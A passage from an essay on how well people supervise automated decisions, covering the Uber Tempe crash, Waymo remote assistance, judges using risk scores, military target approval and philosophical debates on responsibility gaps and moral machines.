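|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected her | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" (an unknown object) | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in its lane, and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
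| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in its path, and holds off braking for one second | Looks up about now |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer left |

Each time the software changed an object's label, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it kept treating the woman as a new object, often a stationary one. A person watching the road would have seen something crossing it without needing to identify it.

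Uber's engineers added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that would prevent the crash altogether, not to make it less severe. The engineers had in effect accepted more missed emergencies in exchange for fewer false alarms. They relied on the operator to handle the missed emergencies, but the software didn't alert her when the delay began.

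The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had full authority to take over, had completed three weeks of training, and had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. She met most of the conditions for a good supervisor on paper, but she wasn't watching the road. She looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road.

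Investigators found that a television programme was streaming on the backup driver's phone. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber faced no criminal charges.

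*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in her position to respond instantly. The NTSB's timings suggest that she didn't have to respond instantly, but she did have to keep watching a car that almost always drove itself correctly. The agency says research consistently finds that people are very poor at this, a problem it calls automation complacency, and that they detect failures less well when failures are rare. A more reliable car can therefore have a less reliable supervisor, even though, by the arithmetic, it needs a better one.

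Uber had made this worse. About five months before the fatal crash, it had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. Supervisors rarely looked at the video from the camera facing the operator, so looking away had no consequences until it led to the death.

The Volvo's own emergency braking might have protected Herzberg better than the person supervising the car did, but Uber disabled it during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and the braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors and came from the manufacturer, but a British research centre's track tests with a dummy also found that the car would stop or slow down a good deal. For an emergency lasting about a second, an independent braking system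 is probably a better safeguard than a person.

### Help from a distance

Driverless taxis have no onboard operator who could get bored. Waymo's cars send questions to remote agents, who advise the software but don't steer. Thubron reports in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team* that about 70 agents are on duty at any time, half in the United States and half in the Philippines. Waymo had roughly 3,000 cars in early 2026, or about 40 for each agent on duty.

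Remote assistance solves the problem of attention by having the car signal when it needs help, but it works only if the software detects that need. In Tempe, the software didn't identify an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) puts the average communication delay at 150 milliseconds for American agents and 250 for those abroad. These delays are short, but an agent would also need time to understand the scene and answer. Remote assistance is therefore useful mainly when a car has already stopped or can safely wait.

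A remote agent can make mistakes even with time to think. According to Blasting News, the NTSB reported that a remote agent told a Waymo car to pass a school bus while the bus's warning lights were flashing. Agents see the scene through the car's cameras, so they may have less information than a driver in the car.

Agents can also run out of time when one event confuses many cars at once, even if there are enough agents for ordinary days. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's remote staff received more requests than they could handle, which left groups of cars stopped at junctions. By March 2026, police or firefighters had also had to move stuck Waymo cars at least six times. In one case, after a roadside fire, a highway patrol officer drove the car to a car park about half an hour after the call.

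Such problems may become more common as the service grows. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars, now in 15 American cities, keep encountering situations they aren't prepared to handle.

### Judges who receive a score

A judge has more time than a driver and often knows things about the defendant that a risk score leaves out. The best test of whether a score helps is a randomised trial of the PSA bail tool in Dane County, Wisconsin. In 1,891 cases, random assignment determined whether the judge received the tool's scores and recommendation. Kosuke Imai and colleagues published the first analysis in 2023, and Ben-Michael and colleagues another in 2025.

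Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who received the recommendation followed it 70 per cent of the time. But they treated harmless defendants as risky, and risky ones as harmless, about as often as judges who did not receive it. This was true for men and women and across racial groups. The score alone had done worse than the judges, so judges who received the recommendation seem to have done better than the score alone but no better than judges without it.

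The 70 per cent figure doesn't show that the score influenced the judges, because a judge who never saw it would often have made the same decision. To measure its influence, researchers have to compare how often judges with and without the score agreed with it. If judges without the score agreed with it 68 per cent of the time, for example, seeing it would have changed few decisions.

The trial could also have missed a small effect. Each group had about 945 cases, and the outcome occurs in about 30 per cent of them, so the margin of error on the difference between groups is about 4 percentage points. The trial would probably not have detected an improvement of 2 points, which would matter across a whole state.

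Laboratory studies also find that people use algorithmic advice sparingly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe one in which participants changed their prediction in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing the advice. In another, by Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019), people who received advice predicted better than people who did not, but clearly worse than the algorithm alone. In both this experiment and the Wisconsin trial, people using an algorithm did no better than whichever of the two, person or algorithm, performed better alone.

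A more encouraging review of 22 observational studies found that where courts adopted risk tools, the odds of imprisonment fell by 37 per cent and reoffending fell slightly. That drop in the odds would lower an imprisonment rate of 40 per cent to about 30 per cent. However, more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the trial deserves more weight.

Virginia introduced its risk-scoring tool for sentencing in 2003, and Stevenson and Doleac compared judges' decisions before and after. Offenders with low scores got shorter sentences and those with high scores got longer ones, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take this as a reason to doubt that risk scores make judges overreliant on machines. Virginia is only one state, but the evidence from courts so far suggests that judges ignore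 scores at least as readily as they defer to them.

### Selective override

Judges' departures from a score follow a pattern. In Virginia they were more lenient towards young offenders than the tool was. They probably understood the forecast but treated youth as a reason for leniency, which the tool did not. In these cases supervision kept a moral judgement in the decision but reduced predictive accuracy somewhat.

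Judges also departed from the tool by race, giving black offenders longer sentences than its recommendations would suggest. They may have known relevant facts that the tool did not include, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suspect bias against members of another group. Selective overrides can bring back the unfairness that a score was meant to remove. Suppose a tool recommends an alternative to prison for 100 black and 100 white offenders with identical scores. If judges reject the recommendation for 40 of the black offenders and 25 of the white ones, they create a gap of 15 percentage points among people whom the tool treated alike. An audit of the tool would not reveal this gap, so the court would have to record each recommendation alongside the final sentence to find it.

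Some overrides correct errors. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied 62 bail judges who could depart from an algorithm's recommendation. In a 2023 version of their paper, they estimated that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm.

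The researchers then searched the case reports for details the algorithm had not used. The successful judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The unsuccessful ones were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although this is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial. Ten per cent of 62 is only about six judges, so the explanation is tentative. But it fits the list of what a supervisor needs, since both groups had extra information and only one seems to have had the skill to use it.

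A court could respond by letting only the successful judges override the score. That might improve predictions, but it would stop the other judges from showing mercy to a young offender for reasons unrelated to prediction. A better rule would require judges to record whether they departed from the score because they disagreed with the forecast or because they thought something other than risk should matter. The court could then check the first kind of departure against what happened later and leave the second kind to appeal.

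### Officers who approve targets

An officer who approves a name in about 20 seconds, as Abraham's sources described for Lavender, has the authority to refuse but little chance to judge whether she should. More time might not help if her file contains only the phone records that the program has already used. She may also have more incentive to approve than to refuse, because commanders can easily see that she has rejected a target they wanted but may never learn that a man she approved was a civilian.

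Experiments suggest that people readily defer to machines when deciding whether to kill. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, by Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024), reports two experiments with more than 500 participants in total. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as civilian or enemy, then had to remember which kind a particular image was and decide whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially.

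In a hypothetical case, someone who is right 70 per cent of the time, and who gives way in 60 per cent of disagreements with a random adviser, ends up right only 58 per cent of the time. Changing their minds would have been sensible if the robot had been more accurate than the participants, but they were wrong to assume this without any evidence.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a larger and more varied group for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an algorithm. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short course on AI could therefore lead an operator to trust an algorithm more without helping her spot its errors.

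Neither study sampled trained officers, who may be more careful. But training can also encourage trust in automated systems. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both of its crew. The system had classified the jet as a radar-homing missile. According to the British inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide, had trained more to recognise general types of threat than to spot false alarms, and lacked communications equipment that would have given them more information. An American review found that Patriot operators had learned to trust the software. They also had a strong reason to fire quickly, because a real missile could have killed them.

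The Patriot crew had the authority to hold fire but too little of everything else on the list. By contrast, a team planning a strike for the next day could ask for new drone footage or call somebody who knows the building. An army that gives such a team only 20 seconds has chosen to do so, usually to hit more targets.

### Designs that might help

Supervisors could decide for themselves before they see the machine's output. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think first, with 199 participants choosing healthier ingredients for meals. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explaining the advice did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, and busy staff tend to find ways round procedures that annoy them.

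Choosing ingredients is very different from approving a strike, and deciding first does not guarantee that people will keep to their own judgement. Holbrook's participants had also made a decision before the robot disagreed, and most of the time they abandoned it. The participants who made predictions about defendants also guessed before seeing the advice, but they changed only 7 per cent of their predictions. The two results are not directly comparable, because the 7 per cent includes cases where the advice matched the guess. Still, people probably hold on to a first judgement more firmly when they have reasons for it than when they half remember an image.

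Recording the first decision also shows how often a supervisor changes her mind and whether the change was an improvement, so a court or an army could estimate *c* and *w* instead of assuming that review works. For bail, the missing outcomes of jailed defendants would again complicate the estimate.

Planting errors for reviewers to catch could counter complacency. Airport security systems already insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage, which tests the screeners and gives them something to find. A targeting unit could mix invented civilians into its list of proposed targets, as long as it had a reliable way of removing them before a strike. If reviewers approved most of the invented civilians, the unit would know its human check was not working. Courts could use invented case files in training, but not in live hearings.

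Supervisors also need to know which facts the machine used and which it left out. A bail report could state that the score ignores the details of the alleged offence, and a sentencing report could show how much of the score comes from the offender's age. Judges would then know when their own information might add something, and would be less likely to count the same fact twice. The results from the successful bail judges suggest that this could help, though that study did not test such a report.

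After the Tempe crash, Uber put two operators in each car again, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and installed a camera system that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. The NTSB said these changes began to address the problem, but it had no crash figures to show how well they worked. The camera can show that an operator is facing the road, but not that they are paying attention to it.

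When a single decision is too fast for a person to supervise, people can still supervise many decisions together. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways in November 2026. The company said the order followed recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. A regulator has time to compare several incidents and can take every car off a type of road at once, but it usually acts only after something has gone wrong. It also needs records, which the law can require a taxi company to provide but which an army at war has strong reasons to keep secret.

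## Arguments that some decisions must stay with people

Some critics would object to a weapon or a sentencing program even if it were better supervised and made fewer mistakes than people do. They think nobody could fairly be held responsible for its decisions, or that it would wrong even the people it judged correctly. Most of these arguments began as arguments about weapons, and they apply unevenly to cars and courts.

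### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap exists when a machine causes harm and it would be unfair to blame any person for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004. He argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they control it, and that they control it only if they can predict how it will behave. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory changes in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict, so neither is responsible. Matthias did not think society could realistically give up such machines, and concluded that it would have to face the gap.

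Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, drew a stricter conclusion about war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An army may fight only in ways that leave somebody justly responsible for the people it kills.
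2. The programmers are not responsible, at least if they warned the army of the risk, because they built the weapon to make choices of its own.
3. The commanding officer is not responsible, because he neither chose the target nor controlled the choice.
4. The machine is not responsible, because holding someone responsible includes being able to punish them, and a machine cannot suffer.
5. Nobody is responsible for the massacre, so armies may not use such weapons.

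The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Sparrow argues that if an army declared the officer responsible, officers would sometimes take all the blame for "actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher's 2017 *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*).

Both arguments depend heavily on prediction, and people can predict a rate of error without predicting any particular error. Suppose tests show that a weapon attacks the wrong people once in every 50 attacks. An officer who orders 200 attacks can expect about four wrongful ones, though he doesn't know which they will be. A drunk driver doesn't know whom he will hit either, and we still blame him. Sparrow could answer that the officer is reckless but not a murderer of prisoners. That is true and should affect the punishment, but the officer is still to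 blame for something serious.

A gap in responsibility does remain if everyone took proper care. The weapon may have passed demanding tests, and the officer may have used it as intended, but it still bombed the prisoners. The philosopher Vincent Müller points out that we don't assume somebody is responsible for every event, and suggests that the issue may be how to distribute risk. If the brakes fail on a well-maintained lorry, there may be nobody to blame, but we don't conclude that it is wrong to use lorries.

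The lorry is a good comparison for a driverless car, whose crashes are accidents, but a poor one for a weapon that picks somebody out and kills them. Sparrow's argument therefore seems strongest against a weapon that can roam for days and attack whatever it classifies as hostile. It is much weaker against a munition that can attack only tanks, in one valley, for 20 minutes, because the officer who launched it made most of the targeting decision. A court has even less excuse for leaving nobody responsible, since it has time to read every sentence a program proposes and any gap would be its own choice.

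Makers, commanders or states could also accept liability before anything goes wrong. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, treat the responsibility gap as a practical problem that regulation can solve. They cite a proposal to make all users of driverless cars pay a tax or insurance premium for the risks they impose on others. If 10,000 cars cause injuries costing £2 million a year, an annual premium of £200 per car covers the cost, and the injured don't have to prove fault.

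A person can agree to pay compensation for harm they did not cause, as insurers do, but agreeing to take the blame does not make them guilty. Formosa and Ryan acknowledge that insurance may leave a "retribution gap", Danaher's term for a situation in which people want to see a particular individual punished but no individual deserves it.

When an automated system causes harm, the punishment may fall on whoever was nearest. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged only the inattentive operator, although Uber had removed other safeguards. Formosa and Ryan prefer to spread responsibility over a network of people, each partly responsible in the way a dog's owner is for what the dog does. Their account fits the Tempe crash better than blaming one person does.

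### Liability for a crash, a strike and a sentence

The law already separates compensation from blame, and does so differently in each domain.

| | Driverless car crash | Unlawful strike | Wrongful sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who compensates the victim | An insurer or the manufacturer | The attacking state, if it agrees to or another state makes it | The state, in some cases of wrongful conviction; usually nobody if the sentence was merely too long |
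| Whom prosecutors can charge | A careless operator, or the company | Soldiers and commanders who acted with intent or knowledge | A corrupt judge, but not one who made an honest mistake |
| What victims find hardest | Proving a fault in the software, where the law requires it | Finding a court that will hear the claim | Showing that the software affected the sentence |

Cars are the easiest case, and Britain has in effect assigned responsibility for them in advance. Under a 2018 law, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company answerable for how the car drives and protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for most driving offences that occur while the car is in control.

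Victims of a military strike have little legal recourse, whether or not the weapon is autonomous. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes*, which had a computerised combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Some of the families sued the United States and companies that helped build the system. An appeals court rejected their claims in 1992 because American law does not allow such claims over combat. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families of the Iranian victims $61.8 million, without accepting legal liability.

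Criminal law has a gap much like the one Sparrow describes. The International Criminal Court can generally convict people only of crimes they intended or knew would happen. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent crimes by their forces, but this rule doesn't clearly cover an autonomous weapon that bombs prisoners, because a weapon can't commit a crime. Legislators could make the reckless use of such weapons a crime. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which a state would have to pay for serious violations by its autonomous weapons even if nobody was at fault.

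A judge can be responsible for a wrongful sentence without being liable for it, since American judges are immune from lawsuits over their rulings. Under federal law, innocent people can receive up to $50,000 for each year of wrongful imprisonment, or twice that for each year on death row, but the law doesn't cover a guilty person whose sentence was too long. Makers of risk tools may also escape liability. A New Jersey woman sued the foundation behind the PSA bail tool after a man released with its help allegedly murdered her son. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that the PSA was not a "product" under the state's product liability law.

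Judges answer for a sentence by giving reasons that a higher court can examine. They don't pay compensation for their mistakes, so replacing a judge with a program would make little difference to what an offender could recover, but it could leave no one who had to defend the decision.

### Whether a machine's decision wrongs a person

Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns against autonomous weapons, argued in 2012 that a machine wrongs the people it kills even if it selects lawful targets. He models his argument on due process in court. Everyone has a right not to be killed arbitrarily, and a killing is arbitrary unless somebody has considered whether the rule that permits it should apply to this person in these circumstances. That requires understanding what a human life is worth and being able to question the rule. Machines can do neither, so in Asaro's view every killing they decide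 on is arbitrary.

In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council that a person should make the decision to use lethal force and feel how serious it is. He later added that someone facing an autonomous weapon cannot appeal to the attacker's humanity. The Red Cross gives similar ethical reasons for wanting to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

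The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher objected in 2016 that victims of an autonomous weapon lose no more dignity than victims of a crewed bomber. Gunners who shell a set of map coordinates never consider the people there as individuals, so if dignity required individual consideration, it would rule out much lawful warfare. A human decision does not guarantee such consideration either. According to Abraham's sources, officers spent about 20 seconds on each name on Lavender's list.

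Asaro and Heyns could consistently condemn the 20 seconds too, but they would then be requiring careful attention from the human, which mere presence doesn't ensure. The artillery is harder for them to explain. They might say that a commander at least decided that those coordinates held enemy soldiers, but a commander who sends an autonomous weapon into an area where she expects only enemy soldiers has decided much the same thing.

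Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, makes a more careful version of the argument. He accepts that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit. He thinks that even enemies owe each other a minimum of respect, which is missing if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only a means by which a soldier kills, however, convention determines whether using it is disrespectful. Conventions can matter a good deal. Most people consider mutilating a corpse a grave insult, for example, although the dead feel nothing. Sparrow thinks a convention that treats killing by robot as disrespectful is enough to support a ban, but conventions change, and the governments that oppose a treaty do not seem to share this one.

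Following the dignity argument could also lead to more deaths. Suppose soldiers would kill 15 civilians in an operation and autonomous weapons would kill 10. Anyone who rejects the weapons purely on grounds of dignity has to accept five more deaths. That position isn't absurd, since many people would refuse to torture a prisoner even to save five lives. But the wrong of torture is much clearer than any added wrong in being killed by software instead of a shell, which seems too uncertain to justify five deaths.

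The argument hardly applies to ordinary driving, because a car that hits somebody has not selected them to die. It would apply if a car chose whom to hit by age or status, which the German code forbids.

The objection applies best to punishment. A court tells an offender that they did wrong, explains why, and listens to their reply, while an artillery shell communicates nothing to the people it hits. There is also no accepted practice of sentencing people without considering them, so the comparison with artillery fails. The comparison with a careless human still works, because a judge who gives a defendant two minutes also shows little respect. The remedy then is a longer hearing or an appeal to a better judge. The objection would be weaker against a program that proposed sentences if a judge heard every offender who disputed the result.

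### Doing the right thing for the right reasons

In a 2015 article, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser objected to autonomous weapons partly because, they argued, no list of rules can capture moral judgement, so a machine that follows rules cannot reproduce it. This objection is weaker against systems such as Delphi, which learned from examples without a list of rules, although a system that matches people's verdicts may still not be exercising moral judgement.

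Purves and colleagues have another objection, which would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. They argue that acting for a reason requires a mental attitude, such as a belief or a desire, and that machines have none. They also argue that it matters morally why someone kills. They imagine a racist who joins a just war because it lets him kill people of an ethnic group he hates, and who obeys every rule of war. Most people would rather send an equally effective soldier who fights because the cause is just. Purves and colleagues think a weapon that acts for no reason is deficient in a similar way, though they accept that other benefits could outweigh this defect.

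The racist soldier may seem worse mainly because nobody would trust him. He obeys the rules for now, but he might murder prisoners if he thought he could get away with it. A machine without hatred doesn't pose that danger. If the soldier were certain to obey the rules forever, sending him to fight would still seem distasteful, but it is less clear that his lawful targets would have an extra complaint.

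A defender of autonomous weapons can also argue that the person who uses them has reasons for the killing, even if the weapon has none. Few people object that a guided missile has no reasons for what it does, because the person who fires it does. This argument works only to the extent that the person chose the target. An officer who launches a munition against tanks in a valley has a reason to destroy tanks there, but if she tells a weapon to find and kill "threats", she leaves it to select people she has no specific reason to kill.

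Some engineers are trying to build machines that respond to reasons. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a delivery robot treats a person in the water as a reason to attempt a rescue. In one sense the robot acts for that reason, since it would otherwise carry on with its deliveries, but Purves and colleagues would say that it still doesn't care whether anyone drowns.

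Functionalists reply that anything that behaves like a moral agent is one. The philosopher Carissa Véliz answers them in *Moral zombies* (2021), partly by doubting that anyone will ever build an algorithm that fully matches human moral behaviour. Better engineering might remove that doubt, but it would not settle whether feelings also matter to moral agency.

For driving, it probably doesn't matter whether the machine cares. Gibea and Uszkai (2026), in *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles*, want cars to have a functional version of phronesis, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom. Such a car would draw on experience to handle everyday situations that rules cover badly, such as another driver flashing their headlights to let it merge. A cyclist has no complaint if the car leaves enough room because of a number in its cost function. Many human drivers leave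 room only because they fear a fine. A driver's reasons are useful evidence of how they will behave in a new situation, but tests can provide such evidence for a car.

Reasons matter much more in sentencing, because they are part of what makes something a punishment. A state could lock one man up for fraud and another to stop him spreading a disease. The rooms and the length of stay might be identical, but only the first man is being punished. If a program chooses three years based on patterns in the wording of the file, the number may be right, but nobody has condemned the fraud. A judge can condemn it by adopting the number, provided she has concluded that the fraud deserves three years. Mercy depends on the judge's reasons in the same way.

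### Whether safe machines are enough

van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, reject the project of building moral machines altogether. They distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. Their example is Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and warns the operator if the caller may be having a heart attack. Lives depend on it, but the operator makes the decision. Similarly, a therapy dog in a care home needs to be safe and reliable, and nobody expects it to reason about ethics.

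They think ordinary engineering can deal with the risk of harm. Lift doors have sensors, lawnmowers have guards, and people don't use chainsaws in nurseries. If a machine is too complex to predict, its owners can restrict where it operates. Nobody could predict the moves of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, but it could do no harm because all it could do was play Go. They also find it inconsistent to argue both that robots need ethics because they are unpredictable and that ethics will make the public trust them. They add that calling a robot "moral" invites people to believe that it cares about them. They want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

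Müller similarly calls it a "dubious inference" to conclude that machines need a machine ethics because they act in ethically relevant ways. *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects* also asks why the ability to produce morally relevant effects should be enough to make something a moral agent. Both are right that the inference fails as it stands, because a machine that can cause harm may only need a safer design, such as a better lid on a kettle that could scald a child.

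Replying to van Wynsberghe and Robbins in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), the machine ethicist Fabio Fossa argues that whether a machine has a moral role depends on its task. If a task takes moral judgement when a person does it, then automating the whole task gives the machine a moral role, whether or not the designers intended it. Corti has no such role because it only advises emergency dispatchers. A fully automated emergency service would have one, and so does a self-driving car.

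Formosa and Ryan describe three situations in which safety alone does not tell a machine what to do. It may have to choose whose safety comes first, as a robot nurse would if there were too few doses of a medicine. It may allow harm by doing nothing. Or safety may conflict with another value, for example when a patient refuses treatment. In the same collection of replies, Anderson and Anderson add that the right action sometimes harms the person it protects. A robot looking after a small child might have to push the child over to stop them running in front of a car.

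Even a simple safety rule can settle a moral question. Gibea and Uszkai mention the European Union's restrictions on bull bars, the metal frames on the front of some cars. These restrictions moved some of the risk from pedestrians to the people inside the cars. A bumper is not a moral agent, but regulators had to decide whose injuries mattered more. Similarly, the three hypothetical fleets of driverless cars were equally safe overall but protected different people.

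Even so, the car may not have to do any moral reasoning itself. Alejandro Rosas, another contributor to the replies, thinks that cars should deal with dilemmas by following the law instead. Alan Winfield, who builds experimental ethical robots, agrees with van Wynsberghe and Robbins that machines with explicit ethical reasoning are not inevitable. In 2019 he knew of none outside laboratories. The dispute is therefore partly about which machines to call moral. The Munich planner contains moral weights that people chose, but it can't evaluate them, so van Wynsberghe and Robbins could reasonably refuse to call it moral. Calling it "safe" instead would not settle what the weights should be.

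The advice to build "safe" machines is even less helpful for weapons and sentencing, because a weapon that was safe for everybody would be useless and a sentence harms the offender on purpose. The distinction between situations and roles is more useful here. A court always has time to keep software in an advisory role like Corti's, and an army planning a strike for the next day usually does too. Aijaz (2024), in *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents*, would give human decisions precedence over a machine's in every domain. That rule is sensible for a court, but nobody has time to overrule a car that has one second to brake.

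Another reason to keep some decisions with people is that they may otherwise lose the ability to make them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins raise this worry, drawing on the philosopher Shannon Vallor. Schwarz, in *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, applies it to the armed forces. She argues that people who work closely with targeting systems come to treat speed and efficiency as moral standards, and stop reasoning about anything the system cannot measure. Formosa and Ryan answer that the danger depends on how much moral work people hand over, so it calls for caution rather than a ban.

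Schwarz's argument is philosophical, and measuring the effect would require studies of officers before and after they used such systems. If the effect is real, it would do the most damage in courts, which rely on judges to recognise bad recommendations. A judge who had not chosen a sentence unaided for ten years might no longer be able to do so. A court could reduce that risk by having judges decide some randomly chosen cases without the software.
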